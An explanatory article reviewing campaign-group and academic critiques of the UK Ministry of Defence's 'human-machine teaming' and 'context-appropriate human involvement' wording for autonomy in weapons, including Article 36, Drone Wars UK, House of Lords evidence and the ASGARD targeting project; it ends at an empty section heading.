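# Civil society and academic critiques of "human-machine teaming" as a description of autonomy in weapons

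## What is human-machine teaming, and who objects to the term?

Human-machine teaming means organising military work so that people and machines with some autonomy share tasks towards a common objective. A pilot who directs several uncrewed aircraft is part of such a team. Broader uses of the phrase also cover an intelligence analyst whose software sorts surveillance footage and proposes what to look at next. Campaign groups and some academics object to the phrase, the systems it describes, or both. They worry that machines are taking over more of the work of choosing and attacking targets, while the word "team" suggests that a person remains in charge.

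### Two definitions of a team

The British reference point is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18), published in 2018. The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the ministry's in-house think tank, wrote it to guide the design of future forces and to help frame policy on automation and autonomy. It looks ahead to 2035 and covers only narrow AI, meaning software that does particular tasks but lacks the general ability of a human mind. As a concept note, it feeds into policy but does not set rules for what a weapon may do.

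The ministry defines human-machine teams as warfighting systems that integrate people, AI and robotics and use the strengths of each to outperform an opponent. The model comes from chess. At a 2005 tournament open to any mix of people and computers, two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who had machines of their own. The ministry quotes Garry Kasparov's account, which attributes the result to the amateurs' better process for working with their computers. By the same reasoning, the ministry would give machines the work that people can reduce to clear rules, such as sorting large amounts of data, and leave people the work that depends on context. One of its examples of work for people is an assault in a town, where a soldier has to tell a combatant from a child who has picked up a gun.

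Human attention is the scarce resource in this scheme. Trials in 2016 suggested that an operator could handle four or five systems at once if none needed concentrated attention, but flying one drone through difficult terrain while avoiding threats took a person's full attention. In other trials, people controlled 80 or more aircraft when the swarm appeared to them as a single object. The ministry therefore expects many machines per person and wants commanders to adjust the level of automation as conditions change. It also holds that risk "will remain a human responsibility" and that people must watch fast-moving machines for unintended behaviour.

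So the ministry judges a team by its results against an enemy. Its definition does not specify which tasks the machine may take, and these may change during a mission because commanders can vary the automation.

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) gives a later, narrower definition that separates teaming from collaboration. Collaboration means work on cognitive tasks, above all decision-making. Teaming covers a wider range of complex tasks in physical space, though the most advanced applications combine the two. The guide, written for policymakers and produced jointly by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit, recommends both as a way to offset the advantages of rival states.

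Kaushal and colleagues define a team by a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. For example, an operator sends a drone into contested airspace under rules of engagement that limit what it does. The drone then classifies targets without direct help, and its classifications change what the operator does next. An artillery gun and its crew are not a team, because the gun produces no information or behaviour of its own for the crew to take into account. Kaushal and colleagues also distinguish teaming from full autonomy, in which a system makes decisions with no human intervention beyond design and initiation, but they accept that a team may have autonomous components and that teaming can be a stepping stone towards greater autonomy.

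The two definitions differ on software that only advises. A program that recommends targets to a headquarters counts as collaboration under the RUSI guide's definition, but British military writers also use the language of teams for that kind of work. Walker and Smeddle (2024), in *Decision-making*, a paper for the ministry's concepts centre, ask how "human-machine teamed decision-makers" make decisions. The British Army (2022) titled its whole approach to robotics and autonomous systems *Generating Human-Machine Teams*. So a critic and a defender of teaming may easily have different machines in mind.

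### One strike, from search to attack

A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, quoted at length in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), gives a short example of a strike. An uncrewed aircraft watches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. To add an invented detail for clarity, suppose the target is a mobile missile launcher.

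The first step is to find a target. A commander sets the area, the hours and the type of target. The aircraft flies the search pattern by itself and scans the ground with its sensors, while an operator watches the video or attends to several other aircraft. Most of this autonomy is in functions such as navigation, outside the *critical functions* of selecting and attacking targets. But in *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, which the campaign group Drone Wars UK gave to the House of Lords in 2023, Peter Burt warned that routine autonomy in other military systems gradually makes autonomous weapons seem normal.

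The next step is identification. Software compares the sensor data with a stored profile of a launcher, flags one vehicle and attaches a confidence score. An analyst can study the images, check them against other intelligence, and ask whether the vehicle might be a lorry carrying pipes, or whether families live in the house beside it. Software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves approval to a person is a *decision-support system*. It need not be on the aircraft or part of any weapon, and could run in a headquarters using data from many sensors at once. Its makers can truthfully say that it attacks nothing, but it still influences which targets are selected, because its users may never look at the vehicles it did not flag.

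An officer must then approve or refuse the strike, judging whether the vehicle is a lawful military target, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and whether the rules of engagement allow the attack. With the launcher about to drive off and a high score on the screen, the officer may simply agree. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called *automation bias*. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence described a related danger, in which AI filters the information so that only one rational choice remains and the operator has merely "the illusion of a human made decision". More diligence would reduce automation bias but do little against the filter, since even a careful officer can check only the material that reaches the screen.

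The aircraft then releases a missile on the officer's command, and the officer may or may not be able to call it off. In its 2011 note, the ministry called the move from this to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensors, without referring to a human, "only a small technical step". It said this would be legal if the controlling system properly applied the law of war. The ministry added that testing and certifying the software would be slow and extremely expensive, and that a machine would struggle with the judgements about civilians.

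An aircraft that took that step would be an *autonomous weapon system*, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), uses a similar definition and considers that such weapons already exist. British definitions have been narrower. The 2018 concept note reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent, although its annex acknowledges that there is no agreed boundary between automation and autonomy. Under that definition, an aircraft that only matched shapes to a profile and fired might count as automated rather than autonomous.

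People in the field describe the officer's role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle from detection to attack. The three positions differ most in what happens when the officer does nothing.

| Position | What the officer does | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves the attack on this launcher | The aircraft does not fire |
| On the loop | Supervises, and can stop the attack | The aircraft fires |
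| Out of the loop | Takes no part once the system is running | The aircraft fires, and the officer has no means to stop it |

These labels specify when a person can act but give little information about how well. An officer in the loop who approves a strike in a few seconds may have less control than one who launches a weapon after limiting it to a small patch of empty sea for ten minutes. Article 36 noted in 2013 that the legal case for ship-mounted anti-missile systems depends on such limits, with the operator understanding how the sensor works and controlling where and for how long it runs. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on the command relationship between operator and machine, the kinds of decision that people delegate, and how sophisticated and reliable the system is.

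The word "team" does not specify the officer's role either. It applies both to someone who approves every strike and to someone who supervises a dozen aircraft and intervenes when one goes wrong.

### The campaign groups and their demands

Article 36 is a small UK non-profit that works with governments and other organisations on the law and policy of weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, it is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that calls for scrutiny of new weapons. The non-profit lists several foreign ministries, the AI company DeepMind and an arms control centre within the British government among its past funders, and says its work is independent of them.

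The group also claims to have pioneered the idea of *meaningful human control*, the standard that a person must understand, direct and answer for each attack. It added "meaningful" in response to the government's 2013 promise that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 objected that this promise could cover almost anything, because a person always sets some parameters for a machine's mission. It proposed three requirements. Those who plan and approve an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a given object was suggested as a target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome. The requirements apply to individual attacks, so one approval could not cover a series of strikes that each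 need fresh thought. In the launcher example, an officer who saw only a score and pressed a button would meet the requirement for action but not the one for information.

Article 36 now seeks a treaty. Its *Autonomous Weapons* sets out the aim of prohibiting only the autonomous weapons the organisation considers fundamentally unacceptable and guaranteeing meaningful human control over all others.

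Drone Wars UK starts from a broader opposition to military force. *Our Mission, Role and Strategic Aims* commits the group to reducing the harm from armed drones and eventually ending their use. Much of its work consists of doing research, recording British drone operations and pressing for disclosure. Its position on autonomy is more selective. Burt asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on those that people cannot effectively control because nobody can explain how they work, they set their own goals, or they act too fast. He wanted states, manufacturers and commanders to have a legal duty to keep other systems, such as automated air defences, under meaningful control.

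Both groups belong to the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the British counterpart of a global campaign that Human Rights Watch (2013) helped to launch with the demand that a human should always be "in-the-loop". Representatives of Drone Wars UK, Article 36, Amnesty International UK, the United Nations Association and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom signed *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021). They asked ministers to support a treaty that would prohibit systems capable of targeting humans autonomously and require meaningful human control over the use of force. They also asked ministers to say plainly whether a human would always be in the loop. Ministers had begun to speak of "context-appropriate human involvement", which the signatories thought weaker than the earlier assurance that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not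 intend to develop them. The ministry adopted the phrase in 2022 as its standard for weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

These groups have overlapping memberships, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be. Drone Wars UK also takes its understanding of an autonomous weapon directly from Article 36. The campaigners mainly dispute the accompanying assurance that people keep control, not the word "team" itself. The 2021 letter and Burt's evidence do not discuss the word, and when the concept note on teaming appeared, Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) found "welcome flexibility" in the note's treatment of autonomy.

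### Three separate claims

Critics of human-machine teaming tend to combine the claims that the wording is vague, that machines are gaining authority, and that human approval is nominal. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two were false.

Readers can test a charge of vagueness by checking whether an officer could learn from an official document what a person must know and do before an attack. Article 36 made this kind of charge in 2013, when it said British policy needed further elaboration to avoid being "so ambiguous as to be meaningless". The coalition's question about the loop raised the same kind of objection.

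Showing that machine authority has grown requires evidence of how weapons and software have changed over time. Burt pointed to Ukraine, Nagorno-Karabakh and the Middle East, where he saw a new generation of weapons with less human control. He acknowledged that an operator could still approve each attack, but worried that a technical upgrade might remove the need for that approval. This establishes that such a change is possible, but not that any armed force has made it.

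To find out whether approval is nominal, somebody has to observe how long people have to decide at work, what they can see, and how often they refuse. Burt made this claim about air defence. In his account, operators have gone from active controllers to passive supervisors as computers took over more of their tasks.

Vague rules, growing machine authority and nominal human approval are separate problems. An armed force could write exact rules and still hand more functions to machines every year. Officers at a headquarters with vague rules could still check each target carefully. Approval could be nominal even where machine authority has not grown, if the operator of a decades-old system has ten seconds and no independent view of the target. The remedies also differ. Better drafting would fix vague rules, limits on what machines may do would address their growing authority, and nominal approval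 calls for more time, more information or fewer targets per person. Dropping the phrase "human-machine teaming" could resolve only the complaint about the ministry's wording.

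## What do campaigners say the official wording leaves out?

Article 36 had been disputing the government's vocabulary for five years before the concept note on teaming appeared. It complained about "human control" in 2013, and then about the word "autonomous". Ministers had promised that Britain would not develop lethal autonomous weapons. In April 2016, Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* objected that officials' idea of these weapons was so "narrow and futuristic" that the promise still allowed others with too little human control. Article 36 asked the government to explain how control worked in weapons already in service and how officials would judge it in new ones.

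### A promise about a machine nobody could build

In 2018, the UK Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous machine as one that understands "higher-level intent and direction" and chooses among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. An automated system follows rules that programmers set in advance, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do.

Image-recognition software that picks out a missile launcher fits neither definition well. It learns its criteria from data, so its output can surprise the people who built it, but it does not understand what a commander intends. The ministry acknowledged in the same document that systems which adapt their own decisions are inherently difficult to test, but its two definitions had no obvious place for them.

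Article 36 argued in a July 2018 note that the ministry's definition required a kind of understanding that, by the ministry's own account, no machine would have in the foreseeable future. By promising not to build such a machine, the ministry therefore gave up nothing, and ministers could sound progressive while the armed forces acquired increasingly autonomous weapons. Article 36 also argued that British officials could add little to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons because their definition described something different from what other governments were discussing. The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms.

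This argument is sound, but it shows only that the promise set no limit. Evidence about actual weapons would be needed to establish whether the ministry was using that freedom.

Article 36 nevertheless welcomed an annex to the concept note, in which the ministry distinguished the ways people use the word "autonomous". Soldiers and engineers tend to apply it to anything that runs for a long time with little supervision, which can include a landmine. In legal and ethical debate, people use it for something with agency, perhaps even sentience. The ministry said that in this sense "no machine possesses ethical or legal autonomy", because a person always sets the machine its task. It also repeated its promise not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. It then suggested that autonomy is often more useful as a relative measure of how far a system can accomplish a given task. On that view, people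 can choose how much of each function to leave to the machine.

The part that Article 36 liked was the idea that autonomy is relative. If autonomy comes in degrees, officials cannot end the discussion by saying that a weapon is not autonomous; they have to say which steps the machine performs and which a person performs. Article 36 called the change "subtle" and accepted that the old definition still stood. It advised the ministry not to rush into a new one, because governments in Geneva disagreed about definitions but were coming to agree that the subject should be human control. Article 36 wanted the ministry to state what control people must keep when they identify a target and choose to apply force at a particular place and time.

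Article 36 wanted the ministry to spell out how military work is divided between people and machines, and it found official language that helped its case in a document about teams. It did not object to the division itself or to the word "team".

Article 36's reading was perhaps generous. Commanders who can increase human control can also reduce it, and the annex listed "risk and efficiency" as the factors to balance without setting a minimum level of control. Article 36 hoped that the ministry would go on to discuss a minimum.

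### From a definition to a standard

In 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence asked for a definition of autonomous weapons that was "the same, or similar, as that used by the rest of the world". Ministers refused, as they had refused similar requests from MPs.

In *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response* (2020), Richard Moyes, a co-founder of Article 36, praised much of what British diplomats had been telling other governments in Geneva. The diplomats had said that people can exercise control by limiting the kinds of object a weapon will attack, where and for how long it runs, and how many times it may apply force. They had also said that operators must be able to understand what the system does, and that different contexts may call for different limits. Moyes accepted the last point and thought many countries could agree on the basis of these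 positions.

He disliked the political message that came with it, that existing law made new law unnecessary. He replied that governments did not agree on what existing law required. Britain might hold that a commander has to limit a weapon's area and duration in order to judge an attack lawfully, while another state might not.

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement that accompanied a new strategy for military AI, replaced the old definition with a standard of "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry said this could mean real-time supervision, or control through the settings that people give a system beforehand. It called human-machine teaming its "default approach to AI adoption" and gave mostly practical reasons: effectiveness, use of resources, and ease of integrating systems and dealing with problems as they arise.

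A day later, Moyes (2022), in *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, gave the first reaction of the UK members of Stop Killer Robots. He welcomed the end of a definition that he compared to science fiction, and he credited the government with recognising a line that machines should not cross. But he wrote that the new phrase "could mean almost anything", and he thought it amounted to the military telling the public to "leave it to us". He criticised the lack of any mention of limits on time and area, or of the need for people to understand what will trigger an attack. He also could not tell whether the government would accept a machine that identified people and fired on them automatically.

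Two of these omissions are odd, because Moyes had praised British diplomats in 2020 for addressing the same points. The government had therefore said more about control than its main public policy contained. The ministry's mention of operating parameters might include time and area, but it does not say so. The omission of attacks on people is harder to excuse, because the campaign was asking for a position on them and Moyes could find none.

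Moyes was also a member of the Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel. According to the ministry, the panel helped to draft its ethical principles for AI but had no part in its policies on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety. The ministry therefore did not consult Moyes, at least through the panel, on the wording he criticised.

Drone Wars UK had a wider complaint about the ministry's approach to the hazards of AI, which it called "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment" when it announced *Fine words, Few assurances* in December 2022. It suspected that officials would use their ethical principles as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" whenever anyone challenged a project. The group's *Military AI* (2023) gives further evidence, recounting a meeting at which a member of the ethics panel argued that principles "couldn't be seen as obstacles". The group answered that principles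 are pointless if they never obstruct unethical conduct.

One panel member's remark does not establish ministry policy, but the ministry wrote in 2022 that it wanted its approach to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. The same document acknowledged that some weapons might be impossible to deliver responsibly, and it ruled out deploying any system without clear lines of responsibility. The principles could therefore stop a project, at least in principle, and the best answer to Drone Wars UK would be an example of a project they had stopped.

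### Evidence to the Lords

A new House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems took evidence through 2023. Two academics who wrote to it agreed that Britain should bring its definitions closer to those of its allies, though each saw limits to what a definition could achieve.

In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, compared the British wording with that of the United States and the ICRC. Since 2012 the United States has defined an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, broadly enough to cover some existing weapons, whereas the British wording seemed to cover only weapons produced with highly sophisticated future AI. Enemark also thought that the phrase "fully autonomous" misses the point. A weapon has many functions, and handing one more of them to a machine might reduce human control below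 a morally acceptable level even if people still performed the rest. This could be true of a government's weapons even if it truthfully denied that any were fully autonomous.

In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Tom Watts, a researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, criticised the phrase about higher-level intent for setting a very high, possibly unreachable, technical bar and for differing from the definitions of many other states. The ministry had by then withdrawn the doctrine publication that contained the phrase. Watts recommended the American definition but was wary of the accompanying American rule, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard he called ambiguous and possibly elastic. His warning applies to Britain too, because the word "appropriate" is just as open to interpretation in the British wording. If the ministry adopted the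 American definition, readers would know which weapons count as autonomous but still not how much control each one needs.

Watts raised a problem that better drafting cannot solve, which is that outsiders generally cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike from public sources. He and Ingvild Bode had used press releases, factsheets and news reports to catalogue air defence systems and loitering munitions (expendable aircraft that search for a target and crash into it). These sources gave them only a general idea of what a weapon could do by itself. Watts therefore asked the ministry to publish more about how operators and weapons interact. He suggested following the model of a presentation that American officials gave in Geneva about a system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds.

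The involvement standard came up at a June 2023 hearing, transcribed in the House of Lords' *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023). Enemark thought the concept might gain support, but said the work of defining it "has yet to be done". Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge who coordinated technology developers for the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wanted to know which contexts the ministry had in mind, who would decide what was appropriate in them, how they would measure it, who would see the result and how anyone would verify it.

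Laura Nolan, a software engineer who had worked with the campaign, objected to building a policy around AI at all, because engineers keep changing what they mean by the term and a machine can act autonomously without any AI. She retold a story from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the story, a navy pilot on a training exercise selected a dummy missile and fired. A very simple system on the aircraft detected that something was blocking the firing tube and switched to another one, which held a live missile. The story illustrates Nolan's point that even primitive autonomy can fail because the machine lacks information about the context, in this case that the flight was an exercise.

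In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee asked the government to adopt two operational definitions without further delay. A "fully" autonomous weapon system would be one that, after someone switches it on, needs nothing more from an operator to identify targets, choose among them and attack them with lethal force. A "partially" autonomous system would have some decision-making autonomy in critical functions. The committee also wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* (2023).

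### Why the government refused a definition

In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the Ministry of Defence rejected the recommendation. It worried mainly that people would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, which it called a threat to British defence interests at the worst possible time, given the war in Ukraine. It accepted that the committee did not intend this, but added that hostile states would use legal instruments to restrain others while developing irresponsible weapons themselves.

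The ministry also objected on technical grounds that the committee's definitions covered what a system could do at one stage of its life, but not the controls that people might apply at other stages. Under those definitions, a ban might include a weapon capable of acting autonomously even if its users always prevented it from doing so.

This second objection has some force, and it predates the war in Ukraine. A definition based on capability can easily cover too much, as the UK Ministry of Defence showed in its 2018 concept note with an example from Nevada. Legislators there first defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substitutes AI for human decisions. That definition also covered ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems and anti-lock brakes, and the legislators quickly repealed the law.

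The fear of a ban is a less persuasive reason to have no definition. The American government has had one since 2012 and, according to Watts, has argued throughout the Geneva talks against stigmatising autonomy in weapons. A state can define a class of weapons for its own policy and still oppose a treaty against them. The ministry's better argument is that capability alone does not determine whether a weapon is lawful, but the committee's definitions were consistent with this.

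Not all campaigners thought a definition was urgent. In 2018, Article 36 advised against hurrying, and Yusef told the Lords that treaty negotiations almost never begin with a definition. The Lords committee, Enemark and Watts wanted the word "autonomous" defined, while campaigners mostly wanted the government to say what the human has to do. Peers were also split when they debated the government's position in April 2024. Computer Weekly reported that some argued for much more caution and others for less restraint.

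### Is the British denial true by definition?

Later in 2024, in its *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the UK government denied possessing fully autonomous weapons or intending to develop them. It explained that it meant weapons that "operate without context appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability".

If the uncrewed aircraft in the earlier example, searching for a missile launcher, fires without human approval of the strike but within the area and hours a commander has set, how it is classified depends heavily on whose wording applies.

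| Wording | What makes a weapon autonomous, or fully so | The aircraft that fires by itself |
|---|---|---|
| UK doctrine, 2017–2018 | It understands higher-level intent and chooses its own course of action | Not autonomous |
| United States, since 2012 | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention | Autonomous |
| Lords committee, 2023 | Once activated, it can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention | Fully autonomous |
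| UK submission to the UN, 2024 | It lacks context-appropriate human involvement, or operates outside human responsibility | Depends on whether the commander's limits count as appropriate involvement |

Suppose the ministry wanted to buy this aircraft. If officials decided that the commander's limits fell short of appropriate involvement, existing policy would forbid the purchase. If they decided that the limits were enough, the aircraft would not count as fully autonomous. Either way, the government could go on saying that it has no fully autonomous weapons. As long as the ministry alone decides what is appropriate, that denial means little more than that the ministry does not field weapons it disapproves of.

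The words about responsibility add even less. In the same submission, the UK government maintained that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, whatever its level of autonomy. If that is a statement of law, humans are responsible for every weapon, and the words exclude none. If the words referred to practice, they would exclude, for example, a weapon for which no commander had taken charge.

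Still, the denial is not quite a tautology. The government said that appropriate involvement must result in meaningful human control, sufficient to satisfy its policies, its ethical principles and the law of war. A court or an inspector could in principle find that a weapon's users lacked such control and conclude that the denial was false. But the wording does not indicate what the inspector should look for. Yusef had made a similar complaint to the Lords about draft articles on autonomous weapons that Britain and its allies put forward in Geneva in 2023. She said one article amounted to the statement that illegal weapons are illegal.

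The 2024 wording improves on the old one in one respect, which is that its denial depends on what people do. The earlier denial was safe whatever people did, because no engineer could build the machine it described. Under the 2024 wording, a dispute over whether a commander's limits are enough is at least about the right subject.

Under the Lords' definition, the government would have had to disclose more. According to Watts, the Royal Navy's Phalanx gun can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision once its crew activates the automatic mode. Lawyers might dispute whether shooting at a missile counts as lethal force, but a minister could hardly have issued a flat denial without explaining when crews switch the gun to automatic and how they stop it. Watts wanted the ministry to publish this kind of information.

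### "Vague to the point of meaninglessness"

Drone Wars UK, in *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), called the involvement standard "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and said that nobody could know how it would work in practice. By then, the ministry had awarded contracts to 26 companies for software to support targeting decisions in the British Army.

Taken literally, the verdict is too strong. In its reply to the Lords, the Ministry of Defence said that an engagement at sea, or a high-speed air defence system, might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment would. The factors it listed included the weapon's purpose, the physical and digital surroundings, the nature of the threat and the risks in how the system behaves. A reader can infer that a weapon used in a city needs closer human control than one used on the open sea, but not how much closer, or what an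 officer would need to know and do before an attack in either place. The ministry had promised more detailed directions in a department-wide policy document, but on the public statements alone, Drone Wars UK was right that outsiders cannot predict what the standard will allow.

Its example also points to a gap in scope, separate from the complaint that the wording is vague. The sentence it quoted applies to weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but the army's contracts were for decision-support software. The ministry's general ethical principles do cover decision support. The 2022 policy's specific requirement for human involvement does not obviously do so, and a clearer definition of "appropriate" would not change that.

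### The case for a standard that varies

The Ministry of Defence mainly defends its wording by arguing that no single rule could suit every weapon. In 2022 it gave the example that a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles may need defences that open fire faster than a person can react. A rule requiring a sailor to approve each shot would leave the ship undefended. The ministry concluded that people can exercise rigorous control without always supervising in real time, for instance by deciding beforehand when and how the system may run.

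Critics largely accept that the right level of human control can depend on context. Moyes agreed in 2020 that contexts differ, and Enemark told the Lords that varying the level of control can be ethically permissible. Under what Enemark called a green-light arrangement, a person is in the loop and must approve the attack. Under a red-light arrangement, the person is on the loop and has a set time to stop it. He thought the less strict red-light arrangement easier to justify against objects such as missiles, and in places with few civilians, which include most sea and air environments but not cities. In some situations he would allow neither, because giving AI any part in selecting or attacking targets would be too risky.

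Enemark's scheme varies with context as much as the ministry's does, but an officer could apply it. A policy based on it might allow anti-missile fire at sea to proceed unless someone stops it, but require a person to actively approve a strike in a town. The ministry made almost the same comparison between sea and city but did not state a rule. The dispute is therefore about whether the government should publish a minimum level of human control for each kind of situation, and the need for flexibility does not explain why it should not.

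Another difficulty is that the Ministry of Defence counts human involvement across a weapon's whole life. In its reply to the Lords, it included testing and training before use, targeting procedures and monitoring during use, and reports and investigations afterwards. The Lords committee had also asked for control at every stage, but had singled out the selection and attacking of targets as particularly important. Careful testing can reasonably make up for a crew having little time to respond to a fast-moving threat. An investigation may improve later attacks, but it cannot protect people during the attack being investigated.

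Even tight limits on a weapon may not give its users enough control. Enemark's example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches an area for enemy radar signals and crashes into their source. Users control it through a time limit and a set area that it cannot leave. But if people unexpectedly approach the radar during the flight, the weapon apparently does not deactivate itself, and users may have no way to call it off. The ministry's 2022 wording does not make clear whether this degree of control would count as appropriate involvement.

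### Which words the critics attack

Set side by side, the objections fall on several different official phrases.

| Critic | Official wording under attack | What the critic wants |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2018 | "Higher level intent and direction" | A statement of the human control necessary in attacks |
| Moyes, 2020 | The claim that existing law is sufficient | New law, drawing on what Britain already says about control |
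| Moyes, 2022 | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Limits on time, area and targets, and a position on attacks against people |
| Drone Wars UK, 2022 | The claim to an ethical approach to AI | Firmer commitments and international controls |
| Enemark, 2023 | "Higher-level intent" and "fully autonomous" | A definition nearer to those of allies, and a specific concept of control |
| Watts, 2023 | "Higher-level intent" | The American definition, and more disclosure about operators |
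| Yusef, 2023 | "Context-appropriate" | "Meaningful human control", in binding law |
| Lords committee, 2023 | The lack of any working definition | Definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons |
| Drone Wars UK, 2026 | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | A policy whose effect outsiders can foresee |

None of these nine objections is about the word "teaming". Enemark mentioned it once, neutrally, as the idea that the ministry had put at the centre of its approach to AI in preference to machine autonomy. The critics criticised the phrases in which the government made promises. Until recently "teaming" was not one of them, because it described how the armed forces would organise their work.

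In the 2024 reply, the Ministry of Defence mentioned "effective human-machine teaming" in the same sentence as its assurance that it can never delegate accountability to a machine. That year the UK government declined to define autonomous weapons, but in its submission to the UN it asked other governments in the expert group in Geneva to help "define a human-machine teaming approach" covering the whole life of autonomous systems. If their definition does not specify what the person in the team must know and do, what Moyes and Yusef said about "context-appropriate" will also apply to "teaming".

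## Is machine authority growing while the description stays the same?

A few months after the Ministry of Defence published its 2018 note on teaming, Drone Wars UK argued in *Off the Leash* (Burt, 2018) that machines gain authority over attacks gradually. Burt called the remotely controlled armed drone a "halfway house" on the way to an autonomous weapon. He thought existing drones would become autonomous weapons as engineers added features, so nobody would need to design one from scratch.

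### One function at a time

A drone consists of an airframe, a payload of sensors or weapons, control software and a communications link, and engineers can improve each part without changing the others. According to Burt, a software upgrade could let a remotely piloted drone fly by itself, or an unarmed drone could receive highly automated munitions. The American Predator began as a simple reconnaissance aircraft and, through successive versions over about thirty years, became an armed hunter with sophisticated automated features.

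Burt looked at functions one by one because a label for the whole aircraft hides too much. People call a drone "remotely controlled" even if it takes off, lands and navigates by itself. He was fairly relaxed about those functions but concerned about the critical ones, which he listed as detecting, recognising and tracking a target and firing the weapon. He also recorded the objection that governments judging each function separately may end up accepting autonomous weapons piecemeal.

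The pressures he described are ordinary reasons to move more tasks to the machine, even if no one wants a machine that kills by itself. An enemy can jam the link to the pilot, so it helps if the aircraft can carry on alone. Sending video home uses scarce bandwidth, so it helps to process the images on board. Pilots are expensive, and computers react faster than people.

Burt's British example was Taranis, a prototype stealth drone that BAE Systems developed with the ministry. As The Register (2018) summarised his account, Taranis could taxi, take off, fly to an area and plot its own route there while searching for targets. Only a person could authorise it to fire, but Burt warned that the rules "could change".

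In 2018 he accepted that the armed drones of the time were not fully autonomous, because people still controlled the use of force. In 2023 he warned the Lords that an upgrade could remove the human approval step. Once a weapon can find, recognise and follow a target, the software is only waiting for a person to approve, and removing that wait may take little more than new code. The ministry had said much the same about the engineering in 2011.

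The technical half of Burt's argument is hard to dispute. The other half is a prediction that armed forces will choose to take these steps, which depends on their rules, their budgets and what commanders want. An air force can automate landing and go no further. Burt named no British weapon that was about to lose its approval step, so three British programmes give a better test of the prediction.

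### ASGARD

ASGARD is a British Army project that uses AI to link sensors to weapons. The Ministry of Defence announced it in October 2024, and the army tested it during a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* describes the trial, drawing on press reports and an army account. A target could enter the network from a drone, a radar or a soldier's sighting. Software then identified it, gave it a priority and suggested a weapon. Altra, a program from the German company Helsing, identified targets and passed them to another system, PRIISM, for legal review, a collateral damage estimate and the choice of weapon.

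If the army used ASGARD against the missile launcher in the earlier example, the software would recognise the launcher, rank it against other targets and propose a way to destroy it. The officer would still approve the strike. ASGARD has therefore taken over detection and recognition, which are both on Burt's list of critical functions. Firing is also on the list, but officials kept a human in the loop for it.

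After a ministry briefing in July 2025, the i Paper reported that the system was technically capable of running without human oversight. Insiders told the paper that they would not rule this out if ethical and legal considerations changed. This is a close British parallel to Burt's point about upgrades, and it came from people who knew the project. But the insiders were unnamed, and they were speaking conditionally about what a prototype could do.

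The officer's share of the work is harder to establish. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, said that a targeting chain that might have taken hours or days now took "seconds or minutes". If that time includes legal review and approval as well as computing, the officer's part could be very short. Drone Wars UK's account includes no figure for how long officers took or how many targets they refused. It is also unclear whether lawyers did the legal review with PRIISM's help or the software did some of it. This matters because an officer who receives a finished estimate of civilian harm along with the target has less left to judge.

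The January 2026 contracts with 26 companies take the project further into what the ministry calls the "Decide" part of a cycle of sensing, deciding and striking. The ministry called the product "advanced digital decision-supporting capabilities", while Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* called it "autonomous targeting systems". The ministry's phrase better fits most of the tender, which includes data integration, pre-trained models, automated workflows and training.

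One of the tender's five parts, unlike the others, covers computing "at the edge", in which a drone or weapon processes its own data instead of sending it to a headquarters. The ministry described this as essential for "scalable, autonomous operations". A drone that can recognise a launcher without a link to headquarters could keep working under jamming, which is the advantage Burt expected to draw armed forces towards autonomy. But the same computing would help a platoon that has lost contact with its headquarters understand what its own drones can see. Either use would fit the wording. Computer Weekly could not establish how much money each company will receive.

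### "Supervised by clever people"

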